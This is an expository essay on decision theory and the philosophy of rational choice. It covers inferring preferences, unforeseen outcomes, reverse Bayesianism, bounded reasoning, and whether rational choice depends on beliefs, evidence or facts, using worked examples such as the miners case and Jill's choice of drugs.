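Knowing an agent's goal, like using Karni and Schmeidler's imaginary lotteries, fixes the agent's values so that its behaviour can reveal its beliefs. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), shows how little an observer can infer from behaviour when nothing is fixed. They split behaviour into a set of goals and a way of turning goals into actions, which may be irrational. Any behaviour then fits a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does, an agent that wants the opposite and always picks the worst act for its goals, and an agent that wants nothing and acts by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that these explanations are about as simple as any sensible explanation, so a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them. An observer also has to assume something about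 what people want or how they go wrong.

With artificial agents, the observer can often choose the goals. Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Need World Models*, proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, an observer can infer from its choices an approximate model of how its actions change its surroundings. The observer gives the agent goals that can be met in either of two ways, such as getting some result more than a certain number of times or at most that number, and notes which option the agent pursues. These are in effect bets whose prizes the observer has fixed. The proof does not guarantee this for agents that look only one step ahead. It also assumes that the agent is good at reaching its goals, which is why the inferred model is close to the truth. The theorem does not cover an agent that fails because its model is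 wrong. To interpret that agent's failures, an observer again needs assumptions like those of Reddy, Dragan and Levine.

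## Unforeseen outcomes, unfinished reasoning, uncertain abilities and unknown tastes

The farmer who sows gravel has a false belief about gravel, but the formula can use false beliefs. An agent can be worse off than the farmer. It may never have thought of an outcome that matters, or it may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them. It may not know whether it can carry out its choice, or how much it will like the result. Jeffrey and his successors defined rational choice without a given table of consequences, but that alone doesn't solve any of these four problems.

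### Outcomes the agent has not thought of

A cook who has never heard of salmonella doesn't believe that it has zero probability, because that belief would require having it in mind. Svetlova and van Elst (2014) make this point in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, a review of how economists model ignorance. They also describe a theorem that Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998, which shows that an agent in a standard model with a single set of states is either aware of every possibility or aware of none. A theorist therefore has to change the model to describe a cook who has thought of rotten eggs but not of salmonella.

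Some agents know or suspect that their view of a decision problem is incomplete. Ghirardato's *Coping with ignorance* (2001) models an agent who knows that her view is too coarse. As Blume and colleagues explain, an act in Ghirardato's theory can assign several possible outcomes to a state, whereas an act in Savage's theory assigns exactly one.

Suppose seed B always does well in a wet summer, which has a probability of 0.75. In a dry summer, the farmer can say only that the harvest will be good or bad. The farmer can't split the dry summer into finer states, as Savage would, and has no opinion about the average value of sowing B in a dry summer, which Jeffrey would ask for. So the farmer has support of 0.75 for a good harvest, none specifically for a bad one, and 0.25 for "one or the other". The support for the two harvests adds up to less than 1, so these numbers aren't ordinary probabilities.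 Mathematicians call this kind of assignment a belief function.

Ghirardato shows that the standard axioms, applied to this agent, imply only that she maximizes a generalized kind of expectation based on a belief function. The most cautious form uses the worst outcome in each cell. If a good harvest is worth 1 and a bad one 0, seed B is then worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. A farmer who used the best outcome instead would value it at 1. This generalized expectation is close to Savage's expected utility but differs from it because Savage's agent never leaves probability uncommitted. According to an earlier version of the paper, Ghirardato (1995), the agent comes to resemble Savage's as her picture becomes finer, provided that it is faithful to the world.

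### Revising beliefs after a discovery

During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) use this case and others to ask how an agent should revise its beliefs on discovering something it had overlooked or thought impossible. Bayes' rule does not cover such discoveries, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities that the agent already considers possible.

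The bowls are an example of a new link between a known act and a known outcome. An agent can also discover a new outcome or a new act. Europeans discovered a new outcome when syphilis appeared after Columbus's voyages. The nuclear chain reaction that Enrico Fermi produced in 1942 was a new act, though people already knew about electricity and explosions.

Karni and Vierø construct states in the same way that made the farmer's table true by definition. An agent with two acts and two outcomes starts with four states. Adding a third outcome keeps those four and adds five more, making nine. Adding a third act instead splits each of the four in two, making eight.

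The agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery. Two further axioms connect the two stages. The agent's ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes doesn't change, and neither does its choice between acts that differ only in the old states. It follows that, for any two old states s and t that the agent thought possible,

p(s) ÷ p(t) = p⁺(s) ÷ p⁺(t)

where p is the agent's probability before the discovery and p⁺ is its probability afterwards. If the discovery is a new act, p⁺(s) is the combined probability of the states that s has split into.

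Suppose the farmer gives a good harvest from seed A a probability of 0.6 and a bad one 0.4, and then learns of a fungus that can make the crop poisonous. If the farmer gives the fungus a probability of 0.2, the old possibilities share the remaining 0.8. The new rule keeps their ratio at three to two, so they become 0.48 and 0.32. This is the reverse of Bayes' rule, which would restore the original 0.6 and 0.4 if a laboratory later ruled the fungus out.

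The theorem doesn't determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayes' rule doesn't determine the starting probabilities either. This is fair, but even if the farmer gets every ratio right, they may still need the missing number to decide whether to sow. Suppose a good harvest is worth 1, a bad one 0, a poisonous one −5, and an empty field 0. If the fungus has probability q, sowing A is worth 0.6(1 − q) − 5q, which is positive when q is below about 0.11 and negative when it is above.

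Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, later derived the rule from weaker axioms, which extends it to agents who have probabilities but need not maximize expected utility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended it to discoveries that eliminate some old possibilities as well as adding new ones.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that the rule is wrong as a general requirement, because a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. In one of their examples, a man's partner tells him she has to work late, and he then sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him.

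Suppose he gave the affair 90 percent and friendship 10 percent. He now gives the party 50 percent and halves the other two, which leaves 45 percent for the affair and 5 percent for friendship without a party. But people who plan a party together are presumably friends, so friendship now has 55 percent in all. The ratio of affair to friendship has fallen from 9 to less than 1, and he doesn't seem to have done anything irrational.

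A defender of the rule could reply that 45 to 5 is still nine to one. The ratios stay the same as long as he sets the party aside and compares only the possibilities he had in mind before. Steele and Stefánsson think the rule's defenders really rely on this weaker principle, but they reject it too, partly because of an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side of these coins always shows a lion, so you give "heads" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads has to stay at 0.5 because the coin is fair, so the probability of lion has to fall, perhaps to 0.4, with 0.1 for Stonehenge. If you kept heads and lion equal, both would be 0.45, and you would no longer give a fair coin an even chance of landing heads.

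One might say that the person in such cases first becomes aware of a possibility, with all the ratios fixed, and then learns something in the ordinary way that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the person receives no further evidence that could explain the second step. They conclude that the ratio between two possibilities should stay the same when the discovery isn't relevant to the comparison between them. This seems right, but the agent then has to judge what is relevant, which is most of what the rule was supposed to settle. Either way, the agent can maximize expected utility both before and after the discovery. The dispute is over how the two sets of probabilities should be connected.

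### Preparing for something one cannot name

A rule for revising beliefs after a surprise can't help someone who has to choose before it happens. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to destroy prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her decision table has one state in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't, but it leaves out the possibility that the moth will eat native plants instead. Australians released such a moth in the 1920s and it destroyed the cactus, but some other species they imported to control pests turned out badly. Someone who knows this history can expect surprises from the next release without knowing what they will be.

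She can allow for them by adding a column headed "something else", which Steele and Stefánsson call a subjective catch-all. They apply the idea to solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the scale needed. Suppose a policy-maker thinks the plan would be 5 units better than doing nothing, on average, over the outcomes she can describe. She gives "something else" a probability of 0.1 and expects it to be 60 units worse than doing nothing. The plan then scores 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5, so she should reject it. This follows from the ordinary expected utility formula, without an extra rule favouring caution. Karni and Vierø (2016) provide axioms under which an agent's preferences reveal how likely it thinks it is to discover an outcome it can't yet imagine, and what utility it gives to such outcomes.

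Steele and Stefánsson think the extra column differs only in degree from the vague possibilities people consider every day. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of swooping magpies. But a cyclist has hundreds of earlier journeys to go on, whereas the policy-maker's 0.1 and −60 come from a loose comparison with other new technologies. A colleague who put the loss at 20 instead of 60 would get a score of 2.5 and go ahead, and neither would break any axiom.

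A single column also can't capture a policy-maker's suspicion that *every* outcome she can describe has some further important feature that she can't describe. If she suspects this, she has no fully understood outcomes to compare with the others, so her preferences can't show how she values the unknown features. An agent who suspects nothing, such as the cook who has never heard of salmonella, has no reason to add a column. The formula still picks out the best act on the cook's list, but it doesn't show that the list is too short.

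### Facts whose implications the agent has not worked out

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) gives the example of a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a certain number, and otherwise it contains $200. The digit is a different number, so the box contains $200. The person choosing has a complete description of the box's contents but almost certainly doesn't know what they are.

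Savage's theory can't represent this doubt if all the states are logically consistent. The digit is the same in every consistent state, so taking the box is a constant act that yields $200. Someone who turned it down for a certain $190 would be choosing less money over more.

Savage acknowledged this problem in a 1967 paper, where he wrote that his postulates require people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. He gave the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π, who would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether anyone could improve the theory in this respect or whether the attempt would end in paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate". His worry is understandable, because if thinking takes time and effort, a rational person has to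 decide how long to think, and that decision also requires thought, often more than the original problem.

In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed solving the problem by replacing logical possibility with personal possibility, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. Something is possible for a person until that person knows it to be false, and a person can know the premises of an argument without knowing its conclusion. Someone can therefore accept the axioms without having to be certain of a theorem that follows from them. Working out the digit then counts as learning something new, much like cracking an egg into a saucer.

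Lipman turns a related idea into a representation theorem. He adds logically impossible states, such as one in which the 10,000th digit is the one that leaves the box empty. Someone who thinks all ten digits are equally likely assigns a probability of 0.1 to the box being empty. If this person's utility is proportional to money, the box is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180, so it makes sense to prefer a certain $190.

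Lipman gives several reasons not to put every impossible state into Savage's table. If the person could bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, there would be at least 100,000 states. The person would have to rank all the functions from these states to sums of money, which is an odd requirement to impose on someone because they are bad at calculation. They would also need sensible preferences given nonsensical information, such as when choosing between three envelopes after learning that the first contains $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

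Lipman starts instead from the person's choices among ordinary acts after receiving various pieces of consistent information. If two pieces of information are logically equivalent but lead to different choices, the person hasn't noticed that they are equivalent. The theorist then adds an impossible state in which one is true and the other isn't. The person never has to rank acts defined on these states, because the states are only part of the theorist's description of the person's choices. Lipman proves that under fairly weak conditions the person maximizes expected utility over the enlarged set of states.

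One of those conditions is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose someone has enough time to deduce a second fact from a first, or a third from the second, but not to get from the first to the third. Lipman's theorem excludes people like this, although running out of time must be one of the most common reasons for not finishing an argument. Another weakness is that different sets of impossible states can fit the same choices.

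The theorem is also very permissive. Lipman shows that, with extra states, even an agent who reasons perfectly but violates the sure-thing principle can be represented as maximizing expected utility. This standard is therefore as lenient here as it is for Blume and colleagues, who also allow impossible states.

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) offers a different approach for people who run out of time. The rules of chess determine the result of every sequence of moves, but no player can follow all the sequences to the end. A player can instead look a few moves ahead and judge how good each position seems. If these judgements replace consequences at the points where the player stops, an extended form of Bayesian rationality still applies to the shortened problem. Chess programs also use such evaluations, and Savage's small worlds rely on a similar shortcut. The result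 is still a form of expected utility, but the player has to judge a position before knowing what it leads to, and a player with poor judgement can calculate perfectly and still choose a losing move.

### Acts the agent may fail to perform

Suppose you would rather see a film tonight than read at home, but you can only get to the cinema by bus, and there is an even chance that the drivers are on strike. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, uses this example to show that the usual formula can recommend the wrong act. Let the film be worth 10, the book 6, and an evening that starts with a long wait at a bus stop 1. The usual formula gives going to the cinema an expected utility of 10, because it averages over what happens if you *do* go, and the strike only affects whether you can. But if you set out for the cinema, you can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, which is less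 than 6, so you should stay at home.

Pollock calls the mistaken assumption "action omnipotence". He notes that practical decision analysts avoid it by rewording the problem as a choice between *trying* to go to the cinema and staying at home. This works here, but Pollock doubts that it works in general, because he thinks any action can fail. Making coffee takes many steps, any of which can go wrong. Moving a finger is much simpler, but someone whose finger is paralysed can move it only by pushing it with the other hand. An agent may even be unable to try. Pollock's solution is to apply the formula to what he calls conditional policies, such as "try to go to the cinema if you are able to try".

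Another proposal, from Brian Hedden's *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012), is that a person's options at a given moment are the decisions they can make at that moment. Deciding to go to the cinema is an option, but going isn't, and whether there is a bus affects only what follows from the decision. Hedden required that a person be able to take each of their options, and that which options they have depend only on their state of mind. Otherwise people could be wrong about what they rationally ought to do because of facts they had no access to. Decisions seem to satisfy both requirements, whereas outward acts don't.

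In *Options Must Be External* (2020), Justis Koon replied that nothing can satisfy both of Hedden's requirements. Two people could be in exactly the same state of mind, while one of them has a device in her brain that would stop her if she were about to decide to go to the cinema. She can't make this decision, so it isn't one of her options. If options depend only on a person's state of mind, it isn't an option for the other person either, though nothing would stop her. The same argument applies to any decision, so if both requirements are correct, nobody ever has any options.

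The device is science fiction, but real people can face the same difficulty. Someone with a phobia may be unable to decide to pick up a spider and may find this out only when the time comes. If Koon's argument works, we have to give up one of Hedden's requirements. The formula doesn't seem to need either of them. It needs a list of things for the person to consider and an opinion about what would come of each, including the chance that nothing would. Pollock's policies provide this even when the person is wrong about their own abilities. Both proposals still define the rational choice as the one with the highest expected utility, and they change only what they assign utility to.

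### Outcomes the agent may not like

An agent can know exactly what it will get and still misjudge how much it will enjoy it. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished decision utility (the weight an outcome has in a person's choices) from experienced utility (how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens). Savage's theorem yields decision utilities. A cook who gives up a point to avoid washing a saucer, but would have found the washing-up soothing, hasn't violated any axiom.

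In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found evidence of such mistakes in orders for winter clothing. If people who order on a cold day overestimate how much they will later want warm clothes, they should be more likely to return items they ordered in cold weather. They estimated that a drop of 30°F (about 17°C) in the temperature on the day of the order raises the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. The effect is small, but much of the regret probably doesn't lead to a return, since people often keep clothes they don't wear.

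Projection bias means that people's predictions of their future tastes lie somewhere between their true future tastes and their present ones:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × future utility + α × present utility

Here α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who assumes their tastes will never change. Suppose a coat seems worth $100 to a customer on a freezing day but will be worth $60 to her over an ordinary winter. If α is 0.4, she predicts it will be worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = $76. If the price is $70, she buys the coat and later regrets it.

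She maximized expected utility according to her own predictions. The simplest way to fit her mistake into the theory is to treat her future enjoyment as an unknown fact about the world, so that the states include "I will like the coat" and "I won't". Her mistake is then an ordinary false belief, which she can correct by checking how often she wore her last coat.

People who know that their tastes may change can also keep their options open. Svetlova and van Elst describe a model by the economist David Kreps in which an agent first chooses a menu and later chooses something from it. Suppose you have to book a set meal today for next week. You think you are equally likely to want fish or meat, and the dish you want will be worth 10 to you and the other 4. Booking either dish alone is worth 7 on average, and booking a choice of the two is worth 10. An observer who sees you pay extra for the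 choice can infer that you aren't sure what you will want. As Karni notes, the states in a model like this are the agent's possible future preferences. So uncertainty about tastes, like uncertainty about eggs, can be part of an ordinary expected-utility calculation.

### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices don't fit this pattern. One of her main examples is having a first child. Nobody can know what this is like before doing it, and it may also change what the person cares about most. Paul argues that someone without children can't assign a value to the experience of being a parent, so the formula can't be applied. Other parents can report how they feel, but she doubts that their reports show how a particular person would feel. She also thinks that people who relied on statistics for such a choice and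 ignored their own sense of their future would give up something important about choosing for themselves. She suggests that they could instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

The best reply is that the formula needs only an opinion about how good an experience would be, and one can have such an opinion without knowing what the experience is like. A patient who has never had a kidney stone can be sure it would be very unpleasant. Steele and Stefánsson answer Paul this way, citing an earlier paper by Stefánsson and Krister Bykvist. They point out that people go to film festivals partly to find kinds of film they have never heard of, and have no trouble comparing this with an evening at home. Richard Pettigrew makes the same reply more formally by including the unknown utility in the description of the state. If someone thinks there is a 0.7 chance that parenthood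 would be worth 10 to them and a 0.3 chance that it would be worth −5, its expected utility is 5.5. They can compare this with a value of, say, 4 for life without children.

These numbers may be rough, and it can be hard to know which parents one resembles. But a farmer sowing a new seed has the same kind of difficulty knowing which other fields are like their own. People can use others' experience as evidence about their own future without letting those others make the decision, so Paul's worry about statistics doesn't seem to be a reason against forming the estimate.

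The reply works less well when the experience changes what the person values. Suppose someone now cares most about a career that would suffer if they had a child, but would care far more about the child once it was born. They should stay childless according to their present utilities, but have the child according to the utilities they would have as a parent. Better predictions won't help, because this person may already know exactly how their values would change. Savage's definition uses the agent's utilities at the time of choice, which gives a definite answer but gives the later values no weight of their own. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes averaging the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. The formula then applies again, but the person has to decide how much weight each self should get.

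## Whether rational choice depends on beliefs, evidence or facts

An agent with settled tastes and a full list of outcomes still needs probabilities, and the expected-utility formula doesn't determine where they should come from. For the wishful cook with the rotten egg, breaking it into the bowl was best given the cook's beliefs, breaking it into the saucer was best given the evidence (the date on the box), and throwing it in the bin was best given the facts. Philosophers have defended all three as standards for choosing well. Much of what they have written is about what people ought to do rather than what it is rational for them to do, and some of the disagreement comes from treating these two questions as one.

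### Gin and petrol

In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone who wants a gin and tonic is holding a glass of petrol that they believe is gin and tonic. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, point out that the example leaves out why the person believes this, which is important. They describe two versions. In one, the petrol looks and smells like gin and tonic, and a barman served it to the person after they ordered one. In the other, it looks and smells like petrol and is in a car mechanic's garage, but the person thinks it is gin anyway.

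| Standard | Disguised petrol in a bar | Obvious petrol in a garage |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative: best given what the agent believes | Drink | Drink |
| Evidence-relative: best given what the agent's evidence supports | Drink | Don't drink |
| Fact-relative: best given what is true | Don't drink | Don't drink |

Philosophers often call both the belief-relative and the evidence-relative standard "subjective", so it can be hard to tell which one they are defending.

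The person in the bar is about to do something terrible but could not have known it, so they are not irrational in any ordinary sense. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it rules out the facts as a direct standard of rationality. An attractive proposal gives the facts an indirect role, though it gives the wrong answer in some cases. On this proposal, what we ought to do depends on the facts, and a rational person does whatever they think is most likely to be what they ought to do. The drinker would then count as rational for making a reasonable guess.

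### Choosing an act that is certainly not the best

Donald Regan described a case of this kind in 1980, and Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, turned it into the story philosophers now use. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have no idea which shaft the miners are in and have time to close only one of three gates.

| | The men are in shaft A | The men are in shaft B |
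|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | Ten saved | All die |
| Close gate 2 | All die | Ten saved |
| Close gate 3 | Nine saved | Nine saved |

Closing gate 1 or gate 2 saves five men on average, and closing gate 3 saves nine. Parfit concludes that the rescuers ought to close gate 3, although they can be certain that it isn't in fact the best act, since anyone who knew where the men were could save all ten. Choosing the act most likely to be the best would be a mistake here, because it would mean closing gate 1 or gate 2, which each have an even chance of being the best, rather than gate 3, which has none. The rescuers would have to be more than 90 percent sure which shaft the men were in before closing gate 1 or gate 2 instead.

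*Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (Jackson 1991) gives the other standard case. Jill, a doctor, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman 2006) gives illustrative values for a similar case: 100 for a complete cure, 75 for the safe treatment, −50 for no treatment and −100 for death. With these values, A has an expected value of 75. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. Jill should give A unless she is more than 87.5 percent sure which of the other two is the cure.

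Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses Jill to argue that what we ought to do can't depend on all the facts. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. When people ask themselves what they ought to do, they need an answer they can act on. "A relative to my evidence, but B or C relative to the facts" won't do, because nobody can sensibly intend both to give A and not to give it.
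2. A rational person intends to do what they believe they ought to do. The philosopher John Broome calls this requirement enkrasia.
3. If what Jill ought to do depends on all the facts, she ought to give whichever drug is the complete cure.
4. Jill knows that this drug isn't A. So if she accepts the fact-relative view, she has to conclude that she ought not to give A.
5. If she is rational, she will then intend not to give A. To do what she thinks she ought to do, she has to take an even chance of killing John in order to cure his skin.
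6. This would be grossly irresponsible. So the "ought" that people use in deciding what to do doesn't depend on all the facts.

The usual reply is that people can be blameless for doing what they ought not to do. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham (2021) imagines that Chen turns on a light to help Gomez look for her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that the switch is wired to a bomb, which kills twenty people. Someone who thinks the facts determine what is right can hold that Chen acted wrongly but blamelessly, like a person who takes someone else's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. On this view, Chen would even have deserved blame for refusing to turn on the light, although refusing would have been right.

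This seems a reasonable way to describe Chen, who thinks she is doing what is best. It helps less with Jill, who knows that A isn't best. As Kiesewetter says, the reply leaves open how Jill could reason her way to the one choice that everybody agrees is sensible. Graham answers that critics rarely explain what it means for a moral theory to guide action, or why a true theory would have to guide everyone in every situation. Philip Fox (2019) makes a weaker assumption, that a moral theory can *sometimes* guide people correctly, and argues that a fact-relative theory never can. This second claim is strong, because people who know all the relevant facts seem to have no trouble acting on them. Kiesewetter's argument doesn't need it, because it requires only one case in which aiming at the best act leads to a reckless choice.

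Giving B is reckless only because of what Jill doesn't know, so someone who thinks rational choice depends on the facts, and counts this recklessness as one of them, is relying on her evidence after all. The relevant facts may also not exist. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the foundations of fact-relative consequentialism "highly dubious" and considers replacing actual consequences with probabilities. If the world involves chance, there may be no truth about exactly what would have happened if Jill had prescribed a different drug.

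### Whether "ought" has two meanings

In 2000 the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, drafted the quarterback Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played a regular-season game for them. They could have drafted Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest quarterbacks in history. Sepielli's *Subjective and Objective Reasons* uses this example to introduce the view that asking whether they should have drafted Brady raises two good questions with different answers. The team should have taken Brady given how things turned out, but Carmazzi was the sensible choice given what anyone could have known.

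Sepielli defines what we ought to do in the second sense as our best try at doing what the facts give us reason to do. He thinks that on this definition Jill faces no conflict, because she had already taken into account that A isn't the best drug for John when she decided that A was her best try at helping him.

The definition has to be careful about what the agent is trying to do. Giving A is Jill's best try at doing John some good, where a partial success counts for something and a disaster counts heavily against. It can't be her best try at giving the best drug, because it has no chance of succeeding at that. Spelling this out leads back to the expected-utility formula, in which the fact-relative "ought" supplies the values and the agent's beliefs or evidence supply the probabilities.

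Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, also hold that "ought" can refer to different bodies of information in different contexts. Kiesewetter agrees that people can use the word this way, but insists that a person deciding what to do needs a single answer. Graham, on the other side, likewise thinks that a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking one question, and that the dispute is about what the answer depends on.

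The miners can also produce an apparent contradiction if we don't keep the meanings apart. In a version that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane published in 2010, the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, and blocking neither will cost one life. These statements all seem true:

- We ought to block neither shaft.
- If the men are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
- If the men are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
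- The men are in shaft A or shaft B.

But the last three seem to imply that we ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that we can't always infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", which is a drastic conclusion. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, proposes a less drastic solution. He reads the two conditionals as claims about what would be the best thing to *happen*, and denies that they are true as claims about what we ought to do. Rescuers who blocked shaft A and found the men there would still have to admit that they had taken an unacceptable risk.

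Andrić contrasts them with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while doing his best to avoid both. When Oedipus learns the truth, he thinks he acted wrongly all along, which seems to support the view that rightness depends on the facts. Andrić leaves this tension unresolved. But even if Oedipus acted wrongly, nobody would call him irrational for not recognizing his parents.

### What an adviser knows

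The best argument for letting "ought" depend on more than the agent's evidence comes from advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This is obviously the right thing to say. But Jill's evidence before then favoured A, so if what she ought to do depends on that evidence, her colleague has said something false. Jill would probably also agree that she had been wrong about what she ought to do.

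Some philosophers have suggested that the colleague is only predicting what will be true once Jill has heard the advice, much as we say "You want to go left at the lights" to someone who doesn't yet want to. Others think the colleague means what Jill ought to do given the colleague's own evidence. Kiesewetter rejects both suggestions, because the advice would be literally false if the first were right and wouldn't answer Jill's question if the second were.

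His own solution is that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have *when she acts*. By then she will know that C is the cure, because her colleague will have told her. This also explains why, if she had until tomorrow to decide and expected to learn more, she might say that she doesn't yet know what she ought to do.

The solution has some odd consequences. If the colleague is out of earshot, Jill ought to give A, even though the colleague knows that C would cure John. If Jill hears the advice but distrusts it, she ought to give A if her distrust is reasonable and C if it isn't. Kiesewetter accepts all this, and also that a colleague who knows about C and selfishly keeps quiet could truly say "Jill ought to give A". He thinks the remark would be misleading, because listeners would assume that it rested on the best information anyone could give her. This last consequence is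 harder to believe than the others, but it isn't absurd.

*Monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, uses the miners case to show that even an adviser who knew everything would have to think about what the listener will do. Such an adviser would tell the rescuers to block the shaft where the men are. But if the adviser could say only "block a shaft", and the rescuers were going to pick the wrong one, it would be better to tell them not to block any shaft.

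Advice shows much less about rationality than about "ought". When the colleague corrects Jill, she learns that A isn't the drug to give, but not that she was irrational to plan on giving it. Kiesewetter himself thinks it obvious that the rationality of a choice depends on the agent's evidence or beliefs at the time of choosing. We can therefore set the facts aside when defining rational choice, but we still have to decide whether to use the evidence or the beliefs.

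### Absurd beliefs and neglected ones

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, holds that facts give us reasons, while what it is rational for us to do depends on our beliefs. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational for you to jump into the canal, but you have no reason to jump. If a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know that, you have every reason to take it, but it would be irrational to do so. Parfit's earlier draft about the miners used a different test for right and wrong. An act was subjectively right if it was what the agent ought to do given what they had *reason* to believe, so unreasonable beliefs could not justify anything.

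Way (2009), in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, compares a simple version of the belief-relative view, which he finds in Parfit, with a similar one from Kolodny. On Parfit's version, rationality requires you to do what you would have conclusive reason to do if your beliefs were true. On Kolodny's, it requires you to do what you *believe* you have conclusive reason to do. The difference matters to people who wonder why anyone should care about being rational. Kolodny's version describes only a person's psychology, so even someone who thought there were no real reasons for anything could accept it. Kolodny concludes that rationality only seems to have authority over us.

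Broome, who also doubts that we always have a reason to be rational, treats rationality as coherence. A rational person intends to do what they believe they ought to do, intends the means they think necessary for their ends, and doesn't hold contradictory beliefs.

Parfit's simple version is incomplete, because it gives the wrong answer in Jill's case. All of her beliefs are true, and the facts give her most reason to prescribe a drug other than A, even though A is the rational choice. To get the right answer, we also need her degrees of belief. If we weigh the possible results by these, we get something very like Savage's definition. So objections to the belief-relative view are also objections to Savage's definition, at least if he meant it as a complete account of rationality.

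The drinker in the garage wants gin and believes that the petrol is gin, so on a belief-relative standard it is rational for him to drink it, just as it is rational for the wishful cook to use the bowl. Kiesewetter objects that people could then escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. Way finds it implausible that rationality could require someone to act on an irrational belief about what they have reason to do.

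The best defence is to blame the belief rather than the choice. The cook has misjudged the egg, but someone who gives it a 0.9 chance of being good makes no *further* mistake by breaking it into the bowl. This distinction is useful because it shows where the fault lies. Persuading the cook to use the saucer might save this breakfast, but it would leave the mistaken belief uncorrected.

But people call the act irrational too, and Fogal and Worsnip think that an account of rationality should explain why. Broome denies that the ordinary word "rational" ever means more than coherence. They reply that Broome himself uses it to mean more when he says that a false belief isn't irrational because good but misleading evidence supports it. They also give an example in which the irrationality doesn't come from a silly belief. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although this gives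 her no pleasure and serves no purpose. Her intention isn't irrational by Savage's theory, which takes her utilities as given, and better evidence about the grass wouldn't change her mind.

An evidence-relative standard handles the drinker's case easily, but has trouble with people who ignore their own beliefs. Suppose the cook still gives the egg a 0.9 chance of being good but uses the saucer anyway, for no particular reason. The standard has to approve of this choice because it is the best one given the evidence. But the choice is a mistake given the cook's own beliefs, and the cook got it right only by failing to act on a bad belief.

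Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, who both defend evidence-relative accounts, reply that whenever a person's attitudes clash, the person's evidence fails to support at least one of them. In this case it fails to support the 0.9, so the cook already falls short of an evidence-relative standard.

Fogal and Worsnip doubt that this is always true, and argue that it wouldn't be enough in any case. They describe two brothers, Tom and Tim, who each believe that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom has tried to fly several times and believes that he can't, while Tim believes that he can. Going by the evidence, Tom is more rational, because he has one absurd belief and Tim has two. But Tom contradicts himself and Tim doesn't, which surely makes Tim more rational in some sense. An account based only on evidence leaves out this fault of Tom's, because the belief that produces the contradiction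 is the one his evidence supports.

### Coherence and reasonableness

Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality. One is coherence, which means that a person's attitudes fit together. The other is reasonableness, which roughly means responding correctly to the evidence and other reasons the person has. The drinker in the garage is coherent but unreasonable, and Tom is both incoherent and unreasonable.

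They also argue against combining the two into a single verdict. Suppose we weigh the drinker's belief, as a reason to drink, against his evidence, as a reason not to. If the evidence outweighs the belief, we can't explain what is wrong with someone who believes he is holding the gin he wants and refuses to drink it. If the belief outweighs the evidence, we can't explain what is wrong with drinking. If they balance, neither choice is irrational, even though there is something different wrong with each.

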